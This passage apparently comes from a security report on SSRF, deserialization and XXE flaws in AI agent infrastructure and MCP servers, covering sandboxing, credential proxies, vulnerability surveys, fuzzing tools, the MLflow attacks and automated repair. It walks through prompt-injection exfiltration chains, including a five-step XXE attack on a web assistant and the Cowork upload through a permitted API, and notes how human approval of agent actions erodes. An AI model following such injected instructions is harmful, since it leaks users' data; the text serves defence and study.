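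Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a container configuration with no network, a read-only file system, an unprivileged user account, and limits on memory and processes. Containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw could let an attacker escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel. gVisor, a layer between the container and the host's kernel, handles most of the container's system calls instead of passing them to that kernel.

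*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) ran MCP servers in containers that permit access only to the files, network addresses and environment variables listed in a manifest. The containers stopped eight of 14 malicious servers from two public collections and partly stopped another that combined several attacks. The other five stayed within their permissions or didn't touch system resources at all. One of them, for example, had an SQL injection flaw and couldn't work without its database connection. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the servers during testing, so these manifests were probably stricter than a developer unaware of the attacks would have written.

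*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 5 of 66 test actions that its policy should have denied (7.6%) still took effect in its sandbox. The researchers had to run the tests on a copy of the system because the sandbox didn't reliably prevent deletions outside the agent's workspace, and a live test would have destroyed the system they were measuring.

### Cloud roles

A container without a role may still be able to get the role of the machine it runs on, through the metadata service. Operators often try to prevent this by requiring session tokens and limiting them to one network hop. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) tested that combination on Amazon's container service:

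| Network mode | Could the container get the machine's credentials? |
|---|---|
| bridge (a virtual network inside the machine) | No |
| awsvpc (the container has its own network interface) | Yes |
| host (the container uses the machine's interface) | Yes |

The hop limit doesn't help in awsvpc mode, which AWS recommends, so AWS tells operators to turn on a separate setting, ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS. In host mode, the setting that blocks the metadata service also removes the container's own role. Latacora considers this an impasse, but it does no harm to a conversion worker that shouldn't have a role anyway.

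Amazon's Fargate service isolates each task from the others. According to the accepted answer in *How to restrict access to ECS Fargate container metadata endpoint*, operators can't block the metadata address that Fargate provides to each task. But they can leave the worker without a role, so there are no role credentials to steal.

The inference server is harder to isolate because it needs its model files. A separate program could copy them to a read-only disk before the server starts, so the server could run without access to cloud storage.

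### Secrets outside the process

Developers often pass API keys to a program as environment variables. LangChain's loader could reveal these variables, and any code in a malicious pickle can read them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) states that containers must not inherit credentials or environment variables from the host. This rule conflicts with how most MCP servers work. According to manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated for 296 popular servers, 79.6% of the servers needed to read environment variables. One maintainer suggested permitting only the variables a server uses, which helps but leaves that server's own key exposed.

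A proxy outside the container can add the key instead. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a sandbox that contains only a placeholder for the key. When a program in the sandbox sends a request, a proxy on the host overwrites the authentication header with the real key. NVIDIA's router for model calls works similarly and removes any credentials the sandbox supplies.

An attacker who controls the container can't copy the key, but can still send requests through the proxy, which adds the key to them. The proxy is then a confused deputy, so it should accept only the methods and paths that the application needs. Even so, the attacker loses access when the container stops, whereas a stolen key works until somebody revokes it.

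The conversion worker has no keys, so it doesn't need such a proxy. Its file system must also be free of secrets. Anthropic warns that even a read-only folder of code can expose settings files and private keys.

### Authentication inside the network

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that administrative pages require explicit authentication rather than rely on network position. With that change, TicketOracle's administrative interface would have rejected the chatbot's requests, unless the fetch tool added a credential automatically.

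Authentication also limits who can send a pickle to an internal socket, as TensorRT-LLM's signed messages do.

Bishop Fox advises MCP servers to use their own credential or exchange the caller's token for a narrower one, rather than forward the caller's token to other services. The exchange is better for the document assistant because a token tied to the user lets the document store reject requests for another customer's contract. OWASP warns against tools that read one user's files through an account with access to everybody's. Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a small set of permissions and requesting more when the user first attempts a privileged operation.

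### How the three flaws combine

Oligo Security's *ShellTorch* describes a chain of flaws in TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models. Its management interface was open to the internet without a login, and anyone who could connect could use SSRF to make the server download a model from any domain. HKCERT's *ShellTorch flaws expose AI servers to code execution attacks* explains that TorchServe had an allowlist of domains, but the default list accepted all of them. A malicious model could then run code, for example through insecure deserialization of a settings file inside it. Oligo Security reported the flaws in July 2023. Version 0.8.2 warned users but didn't fully fix the problem. Requiring a login for the management interface would have kept outsiders from starting the chain.

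XXE can also combine with SSRF and prompt injection. In the original web assistant, the path would be:

1. The supplier's contract contains an entity with an internal address.
2. The parser sends a request to that address.
3. The internal service replies without checking who is asking.
4. The parser inserts the reply into the contract's text, if it fits into an XML document.
5. The model reads the text, and a hidden instruction makes it put the text into the URL of another fetch.

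The fetcher's address check doesn't apply to the request in step 2, because the parser sends it. The redesign blocks the attack in several places. Safe parser settings prevent the request, and if they fail, the request can't leave the conversion worker, which has no network access. If somebody connects the worker to the network by mistake, the internal service rejects the request because it has no credential. The model also has no URL in which to put the stolen text in step 5.

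Deserialization can lead to SSRF too, as with the LangChain object that sent a request as soon as the loader created it. The redesign protects less well against this because the main application, which loads the sessions, needs a network connection and access to customers' data. Object allowlists and egress control have to provide most of the protection.

### Approving and monitoring tool calls

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, but users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these prompts are probably routine. But Hyrax reports that testers in an Anthropic study stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

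Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic reviewer, but one would expect tired users to show this decline over a session. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. The web assistant should therefore rarely ask for approval, perhaps only before it sends a message or changes a record, and should show exactly what will leave the company.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest programs that check each tool call before it runs, and Syed recommends logs that show who caused each call. OWASP says logging and rate limits can reduce the damage but won't prevent it. None of these controls covers a parser's entity request or an object that a loader creates, because neither is a tool call. Firewall logs are more useful for detecting those. A conversion worker has no reason to open a network connection, so even one attempt is a strong warning.

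### Data that leaves through a permitted destination

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack on Claude Cowork, an isolated agent that Anthropic had released two days earlier. By default, Cowork could contact only domains on a permitted list. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, explains that the list included Anthropic's own API. The injected instructions supplied the attacker's API key and had the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

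The attack needed no internal address and no stolen credential. A proxy that overwrites the authentication header should stop this version, because the files would go to the user's own account. The proxy wouldn't stop an upload to a permitted site where the attacker can read what others post.

| Measure | SSRF | Deserialization | XXE | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers in place of URLs | Blocks internal addresses in that tool | No effect | No effect | Image loaders, parsers, redirects from a listed site |
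| Conversion worker with no network or role | Blocks requests from the converter | Confines code that runs during conversion | Confines file reading and blocks requests | Kernel flaws; false text in the result |
| Fetch worker with public addresses only | Blocks internal requests | No effect | No effect | **The user's own data, sent to a public site** |
| Keys added by a proxy | Fewer keys to find | Prevents copying of keys | Prevents copying of keys | Use of the keys through the proxy; **uploads to permitted sites** |
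| Authentication between services | Blocks requests without a credential | Blocks messages from strangers | Blocks an entity's requests to those services | A legitimate caller under the attacker's control |
| Approval and monitoring | Catches some tool calls | Little effect | Little effect | Habitual approval; **leaks that look like normal use** |

### What the redesign costs

The delay is small for this assistant. In Bühler and colleagues' tests, containers added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start and less than a millisecond to each later operation. A worker that starts for every file has the startup delay every time, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a delay of about 50 milliseconds when containers are ready in advance. It also reports that a set of defences for MCP, including limits on each server's operations and on data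 transfers between servers, cut the average success rate of attacks from 53.7% to 12.4%.

Coding agents can lose more time to isolation. Listen Labs' *We lied to our Claude Code agent* estimates that each call from an agent to a separate sandbox adds about 100 milliseconds, so 300 calls would add half a minute. gVisor hardly slows ordinary computation, but Anthropic warns that programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower under it.

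Losing features is a bigger problem for assistants meant to browse anywhere. Fixed identifiers don't work for them, and neither does OWASP's advice not to return raw responses, since users want the page's contents. The company could keep private documents out of any session that browses freely. That would prevent most leaks, but the assistant then couldn't compare the contract with the published terms, as the user asked.

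Small teams also have to maintain these controls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. The initial work may be modest. Two members of Bühler's team each spent eight hours writing manifests for 48 servers, about 20 minutes per server. Their program can also draft manifests. They report 80.9% accuracy from developers' reviews, but that figure rests on only 21 clear answers (17 acceptances and 4 rejections). When they compared drafts with the 48 handwritten manifests, 96.5% of the individual entries agreed.

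A team that can't do everything should probably start by isolating the conversion worker. This takes one container configuration, users won't notice it, and it limits the damage from XXE and malicious files even if nobody has checked the parser's settings. Removing cloud roles that a program doesn't use also takes little work. A proxy that adds credentials to encrypted traffic takes more, because it has to decrypt the traffic and every container has to trust its certificate. Some software also ignores proxy settings, as Node.js's built-in fetch() does by default.

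## How widespread the flaws are, how they are found and how soon they are attacked

The most widely repeated figure for SSRF in MCP servers comes from the security company BlueRock, which scanned more than 7,000 publicly exposed servers in early 2026. BlueRock found 36.7% of them "potentially vulnerable", according to Security Horror's blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026). The post's title leaves out "potentially", and its text converts the percentage into "over 2,500 vulnerable servers".

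The post doesn't explain how BlueRock tested the servers. According to Petri, the research found "similar unbounded network fetch behavior" in many MCP servers, so BlueRock probably counted servers that appeared to accept any address, as MarkItDown's does. Some of those servers may not have access to anything valuable. The post describes a demonstration of credential theft only against MarkItDown. The figure suggests that unrestricted fetching is common, but it isn't a count of working attacks.

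### One tool, several ways to count it

Suppose an MCP server has a tool that works like this:

```
url  = value of "url" in the tool call
page = fetch(url)
return page
```

A pattern search flags a server if its code sends web requests. Data-flow analysis flags it if a value supplied by the caller reaches the request, and might still do so if the developer added a sound address check that the analyser doesn't recognise. A live test flags it only if its tool contacts an internal address when the tester requests one. A reviewer may then discard the result because the tool runs only on its user's laptop or is meant to fetch any address. Internet scans often count the servers that a stranger can reach, whether or not they have a flaw.

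Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, found code that sends network requests in 57.8% of the Python repositories they examined and 61.5% of the JavaScript ones. Among 273 servers, their live tests and manual review confirmed only seven SSRF flaws, so at most 2.6% of the servers had a confirmed flaw.

### The 253 bugs found by ToFu

Ananto and colleagues started with a catalogue of 13,875 MCP server records. They kept the more popular projects in Python and JavaScript, and found 1,404 that offered at least one tool. Only 273 of these ran well enough for a test call to succeed. The others failed to install or start, or needed an account or an outside service.

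The 273 servers had 3,405 tools, and the researchers' program, ToFu, reported 508 possible bugs in them. Manual review removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers.

| Type of bug | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output (the tool repeats hostile text without making it safe) | 115 | 45.5% |
| Path traversal | 64 | 25.3% |
| Log injection (the caller can forge log entries) | 58 | 22.9% |
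| SSRF | 7 | 2.8% |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | 2.0% |
| Command injection | 3 | 1.2% |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | 0.4% |

None of the bugs was insecure deserialization or XXE, although ToFu checked for both. Few MCP servers contain the relevant code. The researchers found deserialization functions in 4.0% of Python repositories and 4.6% of JavaScript repositories, and XML functions associated with XXE in 5.0% and 2.4%, respectively. Many of the best-known deserialization flaws in AI software are in inference servers and agent frameworks, which ToFu didn't test.

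The SSRF count is probably too low. When the researchers ran every check on every tool, they found five more SSRF bugs in one WordPress server. ToFu had missed them because it chose a check that works only on Python programs, and this server was written in JavaScript. However, one run without manual review reported 38 SSRF bugs on the 273 servers, compared with the seven left after review. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Duplicates probably account for some of it, and tools meant to fetch any address may also contribute.

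"Verified" means that the researchers reproduced the bug and read the code. ToFu sent its test values directly to the tools, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could get a model to send them. To justify this approach, Ananto and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which the user asks a model to repeat text that has the form of a tool call, and the surrounding program then runs it as a real call. The attack worked in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and Microsoft's AutoGen. Some models may refuse to repeat such text, as some refused internal addresses in TicketOracle.

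### Six programs on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues also ran five other programs on the 273 servers. VIPER-MCP, from Sun and colleagues, works in two stages, and the table has a row for each.

| Program | What it looks for | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anything that the model judges unsafe in a tool | 119 |
| ToFu | Unsafe behaviour when a tool receives hostile values | 118 |
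| CodeQL | Known bad patterns and data flows in any kind of code | 95 |
| ToolFuzz | Errors and wrong answers when an agent uses a tool | 92 |
| VIPER-MCP, data-flow stage | Paths from a tool's arguments to three types of sink | 48 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, and code that doesn't match them | 46 |
| VIPER-MCP, agent stage | Flaws that an agent can trigger | 11 |

Different programs flagged between 4% and 44% of the same servers as having a problem. ToFu and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged almost the same number of servers, but only 71 were on both lists.

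Whether a result is confirmed as an exploit can also depend on what a reviewer thinks the tool is for. VIPER-MCP's agent used a tool that runs AppleScript, a Mac scripting language, to read the system's list of user accounts, and VIPER-MCP counted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without an alert, because the tool is meant to run scripts.

### Larger surveys and live servers

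*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. Its program, SCAN-MCP, produced 27,123 reports, each with a sketch of an attack and its expected effect. Analysts tested 150 of these reports, from 100 servers, in an isolated sandbox and reproduced the effect in 124 cases (83%). The other reports remain unconfirmed, so 27,123 isn't a count of vulnerabilities.

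In *Hunt Them All*, Trend Micro researchers Oliveira and Fiser got a far lower confirmation rate. They had an AI agent search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories, and it flagged 17,558 possible flaws. A second pass meant to remove hallucinations left more than 15,000. An agent based on another model checked a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438. Manual review confirmed 93 of those, or 4.1% of the sample. About two-thirds of the 93 were SQL injection, remote code execution or path traversal.

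Much of the gap between 83% and 4.1% may come from different standards. Zha and colleagues confirmed a report if they could reproduce its effect. Oliveira and Fiser also rejected flaws that would give an attacker nothing new, such as a way to write to a database that the server already allowed callers to change.

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the 19,000 repositories contain exploitable flaws, with a central figure of about 770. They calculate the central figure as 4.1% of the repositories, but 4.1% is the share of flagged flaws that were real, not the share of repositories that had one. Applying it to the 15,000 flagged flaws gives roughly 610 real flaws, in fewer repositories if some have more than one. The true total could still be higher, since their agents may have missed or discarded real flaws.

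These surveys examined published code, which may differ from what companies run. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable flaws, though several of the flaws may have been on the same server. Of the tested servers, 91.8% had no OAuth login. Lists of such servers also go out of date quickly, as 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later.

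Padilla's findings include SSRF aimed at Amazon's metadata service. The evidence was that a request with the metadata address took 11.9 seconds, while an ordinary one took 0.3 seconds. This suggests that the server tried to connect to the address and did not reject it, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained credentials. A metadata service normally answers almost at once, so the long wait may even mean that no service was there to reply.

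### Tracing data to a sink

Data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, marks values that an attacker may control and follows them through the code. If a marked value reaches a sink without passing through a check that the analyser recognises, the analyser reports the path. The method needs no running server or account, so it can cover thousands of projects.

Code analysers cannot trace input through a language model, because no line of code shows which words in a prompt will end up in the model's answer. They can avoid this problem by treating the model's output, or the arguments of a tool call, as untrusted input and tracing it to a fetch, a deserialization or an XML parse, as they would trace a form field on a website.

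Agents also combine tools in ways that don't appear in the code. Suppose one tool saves bookmarks and another opens them. The first never fetches anything, and the second takes no URL from its caller, so each may look safe on its own. An attacker who can get an agent to use both could save an internal address and then have the server fetch it.

SCAN-MCP looks for such chains by using a language model to work out what each tool reads and writes, connecting tools whose inputs and outputs match, and discarding combinations that don't fit together. In one of Zha and colleagues' examples, a server blocks dangerous words in commands, but another of its tools can write those words to a script that the server then runs. Chains account for 31% of SCAN-MCP's reports. The researchers confirmed 19 of the 20 chains they tested, and the final tool did not produce the effect by itself in any of the 19.

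### Testing an agent automatically

A program can also test tools by running them. AgentFuzz, which Liu and colleagues used to find flaws in 14 of 20 agents, sends prompts to an agent to see whether its model can be led to a sink. VIPER-MCP first finds data-flow paths, then has an agent rewrite its prompts until the harmful value reaches the sink.

Although a successful test shows that the attack works through a model, a failed test is only weak evidence that the flaw is absent. On a server for the Directus content system, VIPER-MCP's first stage found the SSRF flaw that ToFu also reported. Its agent then called the tool with an ordinary public address, which couldn't demonstrate SSRF, so VIPER-MCP didn't confirm the flaw.

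ToFu leaves the agent out and tests the tool directly:

1. It reads the tool's description and the list of its arguments.
2. A language model chooses suitable checks from a collection of 74. For a URL argument, it might choose one for requests to internal addresses.
3. The model writes about 11 sets of starting values that suit the tool.
4. ToFu alters these values repeatedly for 60 seconds, favouring changes that reach new parts of the code.
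5. In Python servers, it records which files the tool opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. In JavaScript servers, it mostly has to judge from whether the tool accepted a value that it should have rejected.

The language model chooses which checks to run on each tool but doesn't decide whether the tool is vulnerable, which avoids the problem Oliveira and Fiser had with models that flag almost everything. When Ananto and colleagues instead turned on all 74 checks for every tool, ToFu produced more than twice as many reports, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false.

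Longer tests would add little, since ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs within its normal 60 seconds per tool and the other 22 in runs of up to 24 hours. Getting servers to work was a bigger obstacle. Of the servers that another program flagged and ToFu didn't, about 63% failed to start, stopped responding or rejected every test before it reached the relevant code.

Automated tests also need a sandbox. During the ToFu experiments, one server deleted files outside its own folder and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

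### The MLflow attacks

The strongest evidence of harm from any of the three flaws in AI software concerns MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning models and agents. MLflow can send a message, called a webhook, to a chosen web address when its catalogue of models changes. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) records an SSRF flaw in the function for testing webhooks (CVE-2026-64849, CVSS score 9.3).

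The function needed no login and returned the other server's reply to the caller. It checked the original address but followed redirects without checking them and looked up the host name a second time. Several of the repairs to LMDeploy, LangChain and PraisonAI had the same two gaps. MLflow's developers fixed both gaps in its function in version 3.15.0.

MLflow had an earlier webhook flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2393* says versions before 3.9.0 sent webhook messages to any address without checking it, although the attacker needed an account. The protection that attackers could bypass in August was added in version 3.10.0, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

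The security company WatchTowr found that attackers used the August flaw to reach metadata services and steal cloud credentials, SecurityWeek reports. Webhooks send POST requests, while reading credentials from a metadata service usually requires a GET. An attacker can get around this with a redirect, because many HTTP clients switch from POST to GET when they follow one. Compulsory session tokens should still have protected credentials on Amazon machines.

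WatchTowr says the attacks began within hours of "CVE assignment". MITRE's record shows that the number was reserved on 20 July and published on the evening of 17 August, which is presumably the event WatchTowr means. The US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, less than two days after publication. The reported delay before the attacks is similar to the 12 and a half hours before the first attempt on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy, but the MLflow attackers reportedly obtained real credentials. SecurityWeek doesn't name the victims or say how many there were.

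### What honeypots recorded

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy copies of LiteLLM, LangChain, Flowise and other AI software. None of the attacks in the report used SSRF, insecure deserialization or XXE, but they show how attackers treat exposed AI services.

Attackers exploited a LiteLLM function that tests an MCP server's settings. The function ran any command in the settings, and the attackers' command installed a cryptocurrency miner, then replied like a normal MCP server so that the test would appear to succeed. MLflow's webhook test and the ContextForge function with the known DNS gap served a similar purpose. Developers may overlook such functions because they see them as part of the setup, but the functions make a server act on an address or command that nobody has approved yet.

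Attackers also read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. Wiz infers that they, or whoever wrote their tools, knew LiteLLM's internals well. This seems likely, because the commands used the program's internal names.

Wiz's account of "blind prompt injection" relies more on inference. On several decoys, Wiz recorded commands that looked up an address controlled by the attacker, which would tell the attacker that the commands had run. Wiz concludes that a malicious prompt made an agent run these commands, but it didn't capture any prompt. Wiz reconstructed the example in its report from the recorded processes and published attack techniques. An attacker who ran commands on those decoys in some other way might have left similar traces.

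LiteLLM also has a feature that can work like SSRF. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* explains that administrators can create routes to any address, including a metadata service. LiteLLM also forwards the caller's headers, which can defeat IMDSv2. Wiz considers this acceptable if the administrators are trustworthy. But The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 294 of the 3,074 exposed gateways Wiz examined (9.6%) accepted an administrator key from LiteLLM's examples, so anyone who tried it could act as an administrator. This figure measures weak passwords, and a survey of SSRF flaws would probably miss the problem.

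Other decoys recorded many attacks. Techzine reports 35,000 sessions against exposed AI services between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* counts nearly 10,000 attempts, including some against a LiteLLM code-execution flaw within days of its disclosure. These totals show that attackers look for AI services, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed and can't be divided among the three flaws.

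### Automated repair

AI-written fixes would help when attacks begin within hours. Ma and colleagues tested whether AI could repair the flaws in LiLCVE, their dataset of vulnerabilities in AI software. They tried all 20 pairings of five repair agents with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). A repair counted as successful only if the program still built, every test attack failed and every test of normal functions passed. The tests used fixed examples of malicious model output, so the results didn't depend on whether a live model would obey an attacker.

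On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a language model to exploit. This was 10.8 percentage points lower than for other flaws in AI software and 15.5 points lower than for conventional ones. The best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 flaws. Two of the pairings with GPT-4o repaired only three.

Successful repairs were especially rare for flaws in which the model selects a tool or supplies its arguments, the closest in the dataset to SSRF through a tool. The dataset has only seven of these flaws, and 12 of 116 attempts to repair them succeeded.

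Ma and colleagues also checked whether differences in programming language, severity, year or repair agent could explain the gap. When they accounted for one factor at a time, the odds of a successful repair were still more than 40% lower for flaws that need a model. When they accounted for all the factors together, the odds were about 22% lower, but the paper gives no margin of error for that estimate. It is therefore less certain than the averages suggest that these flaws are harder to repair.

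Of the 571 failed attempts, 102 produced no patch. Of the 469 patches produced by the rest, 219 (46.7%) kept the program working but failed to stop at least one attack, and 120 (25.6%) stopped the attacks but broke a normal function. The paper's summary gives the combined 72.3% as a share of all generated patches, but it is a share of only the failed ones.

In LlamaIndex, for example, an agent tried to stop dangerous database queries by blocking words such as "attach", but this also blocked harmless queries containing those words. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, an agent made messages safe in one part of the code, but messages in a slightly different form bypassed it. The developers' own fix made every message safe just before the page displayed it.

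GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex are several releases behind OpenAI's newest models, so current success rates are probably higher. It is less clear whether flaws that need a model would still be harder to repair. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the gap between these flaws and others in AI software was three points or less for three of the five agents, but 12.6 and 18.5 points for the other two.
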